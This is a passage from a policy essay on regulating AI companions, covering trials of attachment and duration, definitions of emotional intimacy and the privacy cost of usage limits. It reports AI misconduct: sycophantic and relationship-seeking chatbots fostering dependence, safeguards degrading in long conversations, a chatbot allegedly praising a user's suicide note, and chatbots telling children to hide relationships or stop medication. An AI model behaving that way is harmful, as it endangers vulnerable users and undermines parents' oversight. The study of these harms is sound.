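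The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded. In the first session, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so it may partly be a reaction to the ending rather than a steady build-up. Participants' sense that the AI understood them declined over the same four weeks.

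Appeal and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5, and the most intense version (λ = 1) put some people off. Haber's rule, which treats strength and time as interchangeable, would wrongly predict the most attachment for that version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28, already more than halfway from neutral (λ = 0) to the peak.

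### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the AI less while wanting it more. They found this "dependency" profile in 23% of participants, whose ratings of the AI fell over the month while their separation distress rose.

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person had this profile, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. The difference was about 9 points, or one additional person in 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model and people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

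These figures measure the effect of the model's behaviour and the topic, not the risk from four weeks of use, because both sides of each comparison used an AI for the same four weeks. The profile depends on the direction of each trend and not its size, so it isn't a diagnosis, and someone whose sadness rose by a point or two could qualify.

The relationship-seeking models improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social connection showed no difference between users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. People who discussed emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

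Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had mostly no effect, even though participants noticed it, rating the model's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without it. A month of short chats may produce too little shared history for memory to matter much, so this result doesn't show how memory would affect a relationship that lasts for years.

### Which comparisons were random

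Another 1,506 adults from the same recruitment pool had a single session with the AI and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one session or four weeks.

| Comparison | Random? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | Yes | More attachment, no difference in psychosocial health |
| Emotional or political topics | Yes | More reliance and self-disclosure, slightly worse emotional health |
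| Memory or no memory | Yes | Mostly no effect |
| Four weeks or one session | No | More attachment after four weeks |
| More or fewer minutes a day | Not tested | None |

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them extra, unpaid time to say goodbye to the AI. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model also raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100, whereas one session had no detectable effect.

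The two groups may have differed from the start, since people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be keener on AI. The difference in future interest could also partly reflect how recent the contact was, because the four-week group answered on its last day of use, while the single-session group answered a month after its only conversation.

The randomised groups provide better evidence that duration of use matters. In the first week, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI about 7 points more than those who discussed politics. By the fourth week, the gap was 10 points. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information grew from 4 points to 9. Topics were assigned at random and both groups had the same number of sessions, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain why the gaps widened. Repeated use seems to strengthen attachment when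 the conversations are personal.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

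None of the assigned conditions significantly affected these outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more than others had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The second finding is weaker evidence than the first, though it is often quoted to show that heavy use makes people lonely. Suppose a participant's boyfriend moves out in the second week, and the breakup both makes her lonelier by the end of the month and leads her to spend many more evenings talking to ChatGPT. In other cases, earlier loneliness may lead to more use, or the use may be doing harm. Data on voluntary use can't separate these explanations. Random assignment can separate them because it spreads breakups and earlier loneliness roughly evenly across the groups.

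The trial's null results show only that the choice of voice or topic made no detectable difference at the level of use in the trial. They don't show that an hour a day is safe, because everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't compare four weeks of use with none, and the researchers set only a minimum time.

Hours of use may also be a poor guide to dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants' own sense of dependence on AI did not match some existing measures, particularly time-based ones.

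### Benefits, and trials lasting two or three weeks

Some studies have found benefits, mostly after short use. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. One session reduced distress for at least a week, and about 62% of users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of a control group that only answered survey questions. That chatbot had a narrow purpose and a natural endpoint, unlike a companion designed to keep the user coming back.

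Longer trials have been less encouraging about loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another talked to a supportive chatbot and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot was no better than the journal. Two weeks with the chatbot did no obvious harm, but the students might have gained more from meeting one another.

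In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Guingrich and Graziano found that only 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) carried on afterwards, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%). This is the best evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone, but the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may find it harder to stop.

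*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults that varied how readily the AI agreed with people. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. Those with a sycophantic AI, which affirmed whatever they thought, ended up less satisfied with their real-world social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. They also became more inclined than the neutral group to ask the AI for advice relative to friends and family, but this shift appeared early and persisted, growing little in the later weeks.

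A single conversation can change whom people want to talk to next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather describe an emotional experience to an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Since about two-thirds of participants had wanted an AI at the start, most of this gap seems to come from people who talked to a human and found that they liked it.

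Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Over 28 days, participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when their conversations with ChatGPT had turned personal. This fits the UK trial, in which emotional topics increased the difference.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

Researchers can't easily assign people to years of chatbot use, but they can ask existing users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

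The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small, and Zhao and colleagues found no change in emotional state or general wellbeing.

The benefit was greater for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it was unrelated to how many minutes a day they normally spent with AI. If this result holds up, how long people have used AI matters more than how much they use it each day. The result is tentative because people chose when to open their accounts, so long-standing users may differ from newer ones in their jobs or personalities.

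More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could bias the comparison, though a reanalysis that adjusted for dropouts gave similar results. About 19% of those who finished the two-week condition broke the rules at least once. The trial also provides little evidence about companionship, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity and only 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who stopped using AI asked friends and colleagues for help instead, and some participants described doing so. An exposure rule aimed only at emotional conversations would miss this effect.

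### Relationships that last a year

The evidence on longer relationships comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented personas, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who had used it more intensively at the start later disclosed more to chatbots and used them more for companionship. Sustained engagement was associated with lower wellbeing, mainly because heavily engaged users spent less time with other people in person.

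The links were weak, with indirect effects of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured later engagement, time with other people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. The second survey was also missing 63% of the original participants, and those who remained may be unusual.

How intensively people used chatbots predicted whether they would still be using them a year later, but how long they had already been using them did not. Length of use alone may therefore be a poor sign of attachment.

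Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they report that an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict lower connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that turning to AI could make loneliness worse. That is plausible, but the finding is a weak basis for a legal limit because it depends on which questionnaire is used.

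### Safeguards in long conversations

Duration can also matter because the model behaves differently as a conversation goes on. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of its safety training could degrade over long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, then, many messages later, give an answer that violated those safeguards. PIRG found that safeguards in AI toys also weakened over long conversations.

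OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to help the model detect risks that emerge gradually, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*.

A November 2026 test suggests that models still have difficulty with signs of distress that appear gradually. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart (2026) wrote nine scenarios, with help from three mental health support workers, in which a user shows signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario used the same everyday 21-turn conversation in two versions, one where the user gave all the signs at once and one where the signs came out gradually. Peart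 ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which had a smaller gap between the two versions, met the standards in 68–97% of conversations with concentrated signs and 59–87% of those with scattered signs. Opus 5 performed best but still fell short in 13% of conversations with scattered signs.

Both versions were equally long, so the number of messages can't explain the difference. The models were worse at putting scattered clues together. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes another gradual failure, in which a chatbot makes a patient dependent through prolonged comfort and empathy without ever committing an obvious violation. A regulator who tested only single replies, or only long conversations with a blunt statement of distress near the end, could miss both failures.

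How well safeguards hold up probably depends on the number of messages rather than the time spent. A user who types slowly for two hours may send fewer messages than one who chats quickly for 30 minutes. Splitting an evening into several new conversations might keep the safeguards more effective, but the user would be just as attached to the companion, and clues about their distress would be spread even more thinly. A pause would do little if the user returned to the same conversation, because the model would still be working from the same long history.

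### Which duration to regulate

Weeks of repeated use is the best-supported risk variable for attachment, provided that the conversations are personal or the model shows relationship-seeking behaviour. The medical device standard's "contact days" would measure this better than total minutes per day. But the trials show only that weeks of use predict attachment and reliance, and attachment isn't necessarily harmful. Kirk and colleagues found no damage to psychosocial health from relationship-seeking behaviour after four weeks, and no randomised trial of companion use has lasted a year.

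The evidence that total daily use causes harm is much weaker. Tracking it could still be useful for finding people who need help, because heavy users tend to be worse off. If someone's use rose from ten minutes a day to five hours, the provider would have good reason to check on her, even if the app had not caused her problems. A fixed cap, such as one hour a day, has no comparable basis, because none of these trials randomly assigned people to different daily amounts.

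The risk from long conversations is a reason to test models more strictly rather than to limit users. Developers can test a model over hundreds of messages before release, and the risk falls as safeguards improve. It matters most for people in crisis, for whom one bad reply could be dangerous even on the first day of use.

It is less clear who is most at risk from repeated use. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions, but this is a correlation. Ibrahim and colleagues found in their three-week trial that a sycophantic AI did not have larger effects on people with weaker social ties. The biggest gap in the evidence is on children. The main trials recruited adults or university students, so they can't show whether a 14-year-old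 becomes attached faster than a 40-year-old, or whether four weeks is a long exposure at that age.

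## Emotional intimacy and how a regulator could define it

In the trials, attachment grew over weeks of use mainly when the conversations were personal or the model invited a relationship. A rule based only on weeks or hours of use would miss this, so an exposure tier also needs a definition of emotional intimacy. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* treats intimacy as emotional closeness, which people typically show by confiding in each other, giving support, sharing interests and saying they feel close. It also notes that psychologists disagree about the concept, and that no "ground truth" exists for intimacy between people and AI. A regulator would therefore have to rely on something easier to observe.

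| Definition | Evidence needed | Wrongly includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing: the provider sells it as a companion | Adverts and app-store pages | "Friends" that nobody grows attached to | Assistants that users treat as confidants |
| Role: it acts as a partner, friend or tutor | Character settings and conversations | A brief love scene in a role-played story | Relationships that change or fit no listed role |
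| Function: it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Tests before release | Most assistants with a memory | Simple systems that people love anyway |
| Observed behaviour: users show dependence, exclusivity or distress | Transcripts, usage logs or surveys | People whose distress has another cause | New users, and attachment that users never mention |

### What the provider sells

IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) defines its scope as general-purpose AI that companies market as empathic partners, companions, personal AI, co-pilots, agents or assistants. Evidence of marketing is easy to collect and exists on the day of release.

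Unfortunately, the provider writes that evidence. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) quotes Replika's slogan, "the AI friend to fall in love with", which the company could delete without changing the app. IEEE's long list of terms makes evasion harder, but it includes "assistant" and "co-pilot", which describe almost every chatbot, even one that only helps with spreadsheets. Such a broad list does little harm in voluntary advice to designers, but it would be a poor boundary for a strict legal tier.

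### Romance, friendship and other roles

In June 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. McStay, a professor at Bangor University who chaired the group behind the IEEE document, argues that romance is the wrong target. He and Vian Bakir surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions. Their most-used tool was ChatGPT (78%), and their main reason for using AI companions was to get advice. About 5% gave romance or sex as a reason, while just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once.

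McStay concludes that AI matters more as a confidant than as a lover. The survey supports him on which use is more common, but it doesn't show which does more harm. Two-thirds of the teenagers said AI had no effect on their friendships, and 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with it. If romantic users made up much of that 7%, a rule about romance could still protect many of those at risk.

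*Frictionless Love* studied companions' roles by using a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of exchanges between a person and a companion in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. The model labelled each exchange with the companion's most salient role, and the researchers grouped the labels into ten roles. The most common were friend (36%), romantic partner (31%) and coach (13%). The researchers also used the model to check for six signs of behavioural addiction.

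These results only partly support the paper's call for stricter rules on romantic companions. Signs that the AI dominated users' thoughts and routines were more common with romantic companions, appearing in 29% of those exchanges. Coaches were more often associated with disruption to users' relationships, work or personal goals, which appeared in 25% of exchanges with them. A regulator most concerned about damage to daily life would therefore start with coaches.

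The addiction signs are weak evidence either way. One user wrote that they were blushing and distracted at work after sending a companion a picture of a burrito. The paper counts this as two signs of addiction. In a check of 40 exchanges, the model's labels for these signs were 80% accurate. The data come only from English-speaking Reddit users who chose to post. The study also excluded communities about writing and coding assistants, so it can't compare companions with ordinary tools.

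A chatbot's role can also change. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one adult who turned to a chatbot for emotional support and ended up flirting with it. Another used one character as a confidant, friend and adviser, with some romantic role-play.

An AI's role is most useful as a criterion where a human profession already has rules. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) proposes holding the makers of AI that offers therapy to the same licensing rules as human therapists. A character's name can be evidence of its role. Nguyen and colleagues found harm in the conversations of 12 people, two of whom had taken their problems to a character called "Psychologist".

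### What the system can do

A definition by function covers any system that can form a relationship, whatever its provider calls it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also describes companionship by function, as forming bonds like those with family, friends and romantic partners. California's companion chatbot law likewise starts from a system's capabilities. A regulator could test function before release, for instance by checking whether a model recalls what a user confided a week earlier and how it responds when the user says goodbye. The scale of relationship-seeking behaviour in the UK trial suggests that such tests are feasible.

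The difficulty is that most capable assistants would pass the test. A test that measured only a model's default behaviour would miss the roles users can ask it to play. Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* describes a 28-year-old woman who used ChatGPT to create a boyfriend, Leo. She texted him for hours a day and paid $200 a month for more access, hiding the charges from her husband.

McStay proposes regulating "emulated empathy". He distinguishes weak empathy, detecting and responding to a person's emotions, from strong empathy, which also involves feeling and a sense of responsibility. Today's AI has only weak empathy, and an intimate functionality is a design that makes the AI appear to have strong empathy. He recommends that providers explain this when someone starts using a product, repeat it during long sessions, and watch for early signs of dependency.

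This distinction gives a good reason for disclosure, since nearly a quarter of the teenagers in McStay's survey believed that AI can feel. But the distinction separates AI from people and doesn't rank AI products against each other. McStay finds emulated empathy in every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm. He accepts that a broad definition would be hard to write into a statute, and that well-funded developers would argue that their products fall just outside it.

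A function test could also set its threshold too high. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* examined 14,081 posts and comments about Replika written before 2021, while the app ran on much simpler software. About half contained intimate language, such as "I love" or "best friend". The paper counted keywords, so "I love the new update" would qualify, but some users were clearly attached to a system that would do badly on a modern conversation test.

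### How users behave

Nguyen and colleagues offer the most detailed list of behavioural signs. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. They used 44 earlier publications to compile a list of 14 behaviours that a reader could recognise in a transcript, such as seeking comfort from the AI, letting it judge whether one's feelings are justified, and saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people. They listed 35 kinds of harm separately to check whether overreliance and harm occur together.

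Adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated their conversations. The researchers removed 41 transcripts that contained only role-played stories, which left 114 from 110 people. Three to five coders labelled every turn in each transcript. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and at least one harm in 10.5%.

A tier that began at the first sign would therefore cover most people in the sample. The most common sign, found in 58 transcripts, was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which Nguyen and colleagues do not consider harmful in itself. Claims that the AI was uniquely able to meet the user's needs appeared in five transcripts, and compulsive return to the AI in one. Five transcripts contained 61% of all turns with signs of overreliance. For these reasons, Nguyen and colleagues want providers to respond to recurring combinations of behaviours rather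 than to isolated signs.

The coders agreed fairly well. Their median score for the overreliance behaviours was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest score, 0.53, was for compulsive return. Open-source language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours to the researchers' standard, but failed completely on two that a regulator would especially want to find: compulsive return and users saying they no longer needed other people.

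Even a good detector could raise many false alarms. The researchers tested theirs on sets with one real example for every four other messages. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the messages that show emotional dependence, and 80% of its alarms are correct. It must then be wrongly flagging 5% of the other messages. In the full transcripts, only about 1.4% of users' messages showed emotional dependence. Out of 10,000 messages, the detector would catch 112 of the 140 real cases and wrongly flag 493 others, so the share of correct alarms would be

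112 / (112 + 493) ≈ 19%.

The true figure might be better because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately difficult. Still, a provider that acted on every alarm would often interrupt people who were fine.

The study provides only limited evidence that overreliance leads to harm. Its list of harms includes dependency and attachment, so it overlaps with overreliance partly by definition. The study also provides little evidence about change over time, because the median history spanned only about a tenth of a day among the 63 people whose records had usable dates.

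The deeper problem with using observed behaviour to measure exposure is that dependence is one of the effects the rule is supposed to prevent. A regulator who graded noise by counting deaf workers would always act too late. Signs of dependence could still prompt a regulator to reassess a product, just as occupational health uses hearing tests to find where noise limits have failed.

### Ning and Ding's classification

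Ning and Ding combine function with observed behaviour. They score a system as minimal, moderate or deep on each of four dimensions:

- cyber, meaning how much it processes, remembers and decides without human approval;
- physical, meaning how far it senses and acts on its surroundings;
- social, meaning how often and how deeply it takes part in people's relationships;
- thinking, meaning how far it plans, adapts and sets its own goals.

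The scores place the system in one of three classes.

| Class | Scores | Examples | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | Minimal social score, one or two others moderate or deep | Factory robot arms, recommendation algorithms | Stronger product liability and safety certification |
| Socially-Aware Interactors | Three or more dimensions, with at least a moderate social score | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care, transparency, continuity of service |
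| CPST-Integrated Agents | Deep on all four | Possible future general AI | Qualified legal personhood |

The social score has priority, so a system that scores at least moderate on it is a candidate for the middle class whatever its other scores. This seems to conflict with the requirement for three dimensions. The teenager's companion app might have a deep social score and a moderate cyber score, but it has no body and little ability to plan, so it is too social for the bottom class and has too few dimensions for the middle one. Ning and Ding would send borderline cases to a review involving the regulator, the company and representatives of the people affected, but a text-only companion should be easy to classify.

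The proposed measures would be hard to apply consistently. One is the Godspeed questionnaire, on which people rate how humanlike, lively, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems. Someone could give a robot top marks after five minutes without becoming attached to it. Another is centrality, which measures how well connected something is in a social network. A hotel robot that greets 500 guests a day has 500 connections, while a companion that is one woman's only confidant has one, so the hotel robot would score higher. The ranking could reverse if all copies of an app counted as one entity, because a popular companion would then have millions of connections.

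Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has validated the combined scores, that ratings may vary between evaluators and cultures, and that the line between the lower two classes needs to be more precise. The agreement among Nguyen and colleagues' coders suggests that assessors would do better with narrow, written descriptions of behaviour than with a general judgment of "moderate" or "deep".

The most useful part of the scheme is reassessment, which would follow a major software update, reports that people's relationships with the system have changed, or a set period of use, such as 12 months. A year is a long time to wait, since participants in the UK trial became more attached within four weeks. The scheme does not specify whose relationship counts. If a cleaning robot becomes one elderly man's main companion, it is unclear whether the manufacturer's duties change for his robot alone or for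 every unit sold.

The top class concerns legal personhood, or whether an AI system could itself bear duties, hold rights and enter into agreements. A user's exposure to an intimate system does not depend on its legal status, so a lawmaker could adopt the lower two classes without the third. Ning and Ding would also give systems in the middle class limited rights, such as protection against arbitrary deactivation, but only to protect the people attached to them. Requiring the company to keep the service running or give notice would protect the same people without giving the system any rights.

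### The argument from family law

All of these definitions rest on the assumption that the state has a legitimate role in regulating intimacy. Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, defends that assumption. Family law already supports relationships that help people flourish and intervenes in abusive ones, even though many people think of relationships as private. People also become attached to AI companions, and attachment makes them vulnerable. She concludes that the state has the same interests in supporting good relationships with AI companions and intervening in abusive ones, even though only the person feels anything.

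Under her argument, the party to regulate is also clear: it is the company that makes the companion. Abuse often depends on an imbalance of power, and a company that designs a companion to be hard to leave has power over its users. A regulator that leaves the company alone is choosing to leave it with that power. Huntington says in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* that regulating AI only as a product or only as a service starts from the wrong perspective.

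She raises the objection that family law largely ignores friendship and that many AI companions resemble friends more than spouses. She replies that she is drawing lessons from family law, not proposing to apply it directly. She adds that its scope has grown before, as when protection against domestic violence spread from spouses to cohabiting and dating partners.

Family law is less helpful on how to measure intimacy. It mostly relies on formal status, such as marriage or parenthood, which relationships with chatbots don't have. Huntington reports that only a minority of US states explicitly regulate emotional abuse between partners, partly because it, too, is hard to define and prove. Proof may be easier with AI, since companies appear to record what their companions say.

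### Four hard cases

Since each definition fails in some cases, a regulator could use them at different stages. It would use a product's function to decide whether the product needs review, and could then raise or lower the product's tier based on evidence of how users behave. The regulator could also use marketing as a reason to put a product in the tier, but never to remove it. A product with a role such as therapist would also have to meet that profession's duties. Some products would still be hard to classify.

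Suppose a student uses a writing assistant for her essays. She asks it to help word a message to her ex-boyfriend, and a month later she is telling it about the breakup every night. Its marketing and its official role would both put the product in the lowest tier. A function test would put it in a higher tier if it retains memory between sessions, but that tier would also apply to thousands of customers who only want their punctuation checked. Duties that apply whenever a conversation becomes personal would suit this product better than a single tier for all its users.

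A widower might have an app imitate his late wife using her old messages. Replika reportedly began in 2017 with a similar purpose, as a digital monument to its co-founder's dead friend. The widower's shared history comes from the marriage, so the intimacy exists before his first conversation with the app. He could use it once a year, on her birthday, and still be badly hurt if an update changed how it talks, yet counting hours of use would put the app in the lowest tier. His behaviour would also be hard to interpret, because longing, distress and withdrawal from other people are ordinary parts of grief.

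A seven-year-old loves the AI tutor that is teaching her to read. Ning and Ding would place the tutor in their middle class, while a rule about romance wouldn't cover it. Her affection doesn't prove harm, since children love human teachers too, and Huntington thinks that AI companions may help children learn to read. The adult transcripts can't show what unhealthy reliance looks like at seven. A regulator might learn more from whether she still plays with friends and how she copes when the tutor is unavailable. The closure of Moxie suggests that at least one duty, planning how the service will end, should apply whatever her tier.

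The last case is a care robot that talks to a woman with dementia and helps her out of bed. She may not be able to answer a questionnaire reliably, and her distress when the robot leaves the room could be a symptom of her illness. If she is reminded that it is a machine, she may forget within minutes. Relatives or nurses could report on her behalf, but a nursing home that uses the robot to save on staff has a reason to describe the relationship as happy. Her vulnerability is much easier to establish than her intimacy with the robot, so the law could base the stricter duties on her diagnosis without requiring proof that she is attached.

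## Private use and the cost of measuring it

The use of an AI system can be private in three senses: the user is alone with it, it operates in the home, or the user tells it things they would tell no one else. All three may apply when a woman with dementia spends whole nights with a care robot in her bedroom, but they don't always occur together. A man on a crowded train can type to an AI companion without anyone around him knowing what he is confiding. A robot vacuum in a busy kitchen operates in a home, but it is rarely alone with anyone and nobody tells it secrets. Each kind of privacy creates a different risk, and a regulator would need different evidence to measure it.

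### Nobody there to notice

When someone uses a companion alone, no one else is there to notice that a conversation has gone wrong and call for help. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, lists deaths and attacks in which chatbots allegedly played a part. In July 2025, a 23-year-old Texan sat alone in his car and exchanged messages with ChatGPT for four hours before he died by suicide. The chatbot allegedly encouraged him and praised his suicide note.

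Some chatbots also reportedly encourage secrecy. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports that chatbots had told children to hide romantic relationships with them. One chatbot reportedly told a child to stop taking a prescribed psychiatric medicine and explained how to hide this from the parents. The committee also quotes researchers who warn of an "echo chamber of one", in which a chatbot and its user reinforce each other's beliefs with nobody else there to disagree.

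These cases don't show how much being alone adds to the risk. Most people probably use chatbots alone, so most of the harm would occur in solitary use even if solitude made no difference. None of the trials on duration of use compared people who used a chatbot alone with people who used it in company. Being alone can also protect people. For example, a woman asking a chatbot how to leave a violent husband is safer if he isn't in the room.

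### Devices that see and hear the household

Many home robots use cameras to find their way around, so they can also record the people who live there. In early 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a video game controller and found that its credentials also gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, including live video, sound and maps of people's homes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026). DJI says it has fixed the flaw, and it promised him a $30,000 reward, DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports. The cameras could show guests as well as owners, whether or not they talked to the vacuum, so a rule that measured exposure by hours of conversation would have counted none.

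Remote viewing is part of the service for NEO, 1X's home humanoid. When the robot can't do a chore, an employee in a virtual-reality headset can operate it and see through its cameras. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter. OODA Loop reports that 1X still planned to offer remote help when it delivers the robots.

Owners use an app to decide when an operator may take over, according to The Jerusalem Post. They can also blur people in the operator's view and mark areas as off limits. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said the company needs customers' data to improve the product and accepted that a security breach is always possible. The camera makes a home less private, but it might also let an operator notice that an elderly owner has fallen.

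### Confidences that a company holds

*Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) found that users come to treat their companion chats like a diary and see access by staff or moderators as an intrusion. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI. These users knew that the company might misuse what they wrote and held some things back, but many felt powerless over what happened to the rest. The chatbots' humanlike design sometimes led them to share more than they had intended.

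Companies have commercial reasons to invite such disclosure. Replika shows users a "diary" written by their companion, and some entries seem to prompt them to reveal more about themselves, according to *Playing Games with My Heart*. Paradot told a test user that it was creating memories, then asked the user to subscribe to see them.

The same evaluation covered the privacy policies of five companion apps. Linky and Nomi said they could use data for "any purpose", which breaches EU law, according to the evaluation. HiWaifu's terms were ambiguous about whether it shared messages with third parties. Italy's data protection authority has fined Replika's maker €5 million over similar issues. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) notes that some companion platforms say they may keep using de-identified data after an account is deleted, so deletion may not protect users much. A long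 account of a user's marriage and job could identify them even without their name.

Stored conversations can also leak. Bondu, a maker of AI-enabled stuffed animals, left more than 50,000 logs of children's chats open to anyone with a Gmail account, along with names and birth dates. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that Bondu quickly closed the gap and found no sign that anyone had used it except the researchers who discovered it. Digital Watch's *Critical AI toy security failure exposes children’s data* reports that the leak came through a portal meant to help parents supervise their children.

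### What a one-hour limit has to record

Suppose a law allows under-18s one hour a day with companion AI. The provider first has to decide what counts as use. A teenager sends messages at 9:00, 9:04, 9:30 and 9:33. She has used 7 minutes of her hour if the provider treats any gap of more than five minutes as a break, but 33 minutes if it treats only gaps of more than half an hour as breaks.

Once the provider has settled that, it needs only an account number, her local date and a running total that resets at midnight. It doesn't have to keep what she wrote.

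A company's total of a teenager's time with its companion misses any time she spends in a rival's app or under a second account, perhaps on a friend's tablet. OpenAI banned the account of an 18-year-old eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and learned only after the attack that she had opened another. A teenager who wanted a second hour with her companion could also open a second account. To add up her time across apps, companies would have to share an identifier for her, and someone would then hold a list of which teenagers use companions and for how long.

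A better-targeted rule would be more intrusive. Privacy of use is the hardest variable in an exposure tier to measure without intruding on it. The trials linked attachment to personal conversations, but limiting only those would require software to read every conversation to decide which ones counted. To count only the time the teenager spends alone, her phone would have to watch or listen for other people. Time and place are poor substitutes, since at 11 p.m. in her bedroom she could be alone or showing the app to her sister.

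### Why age checks come with it

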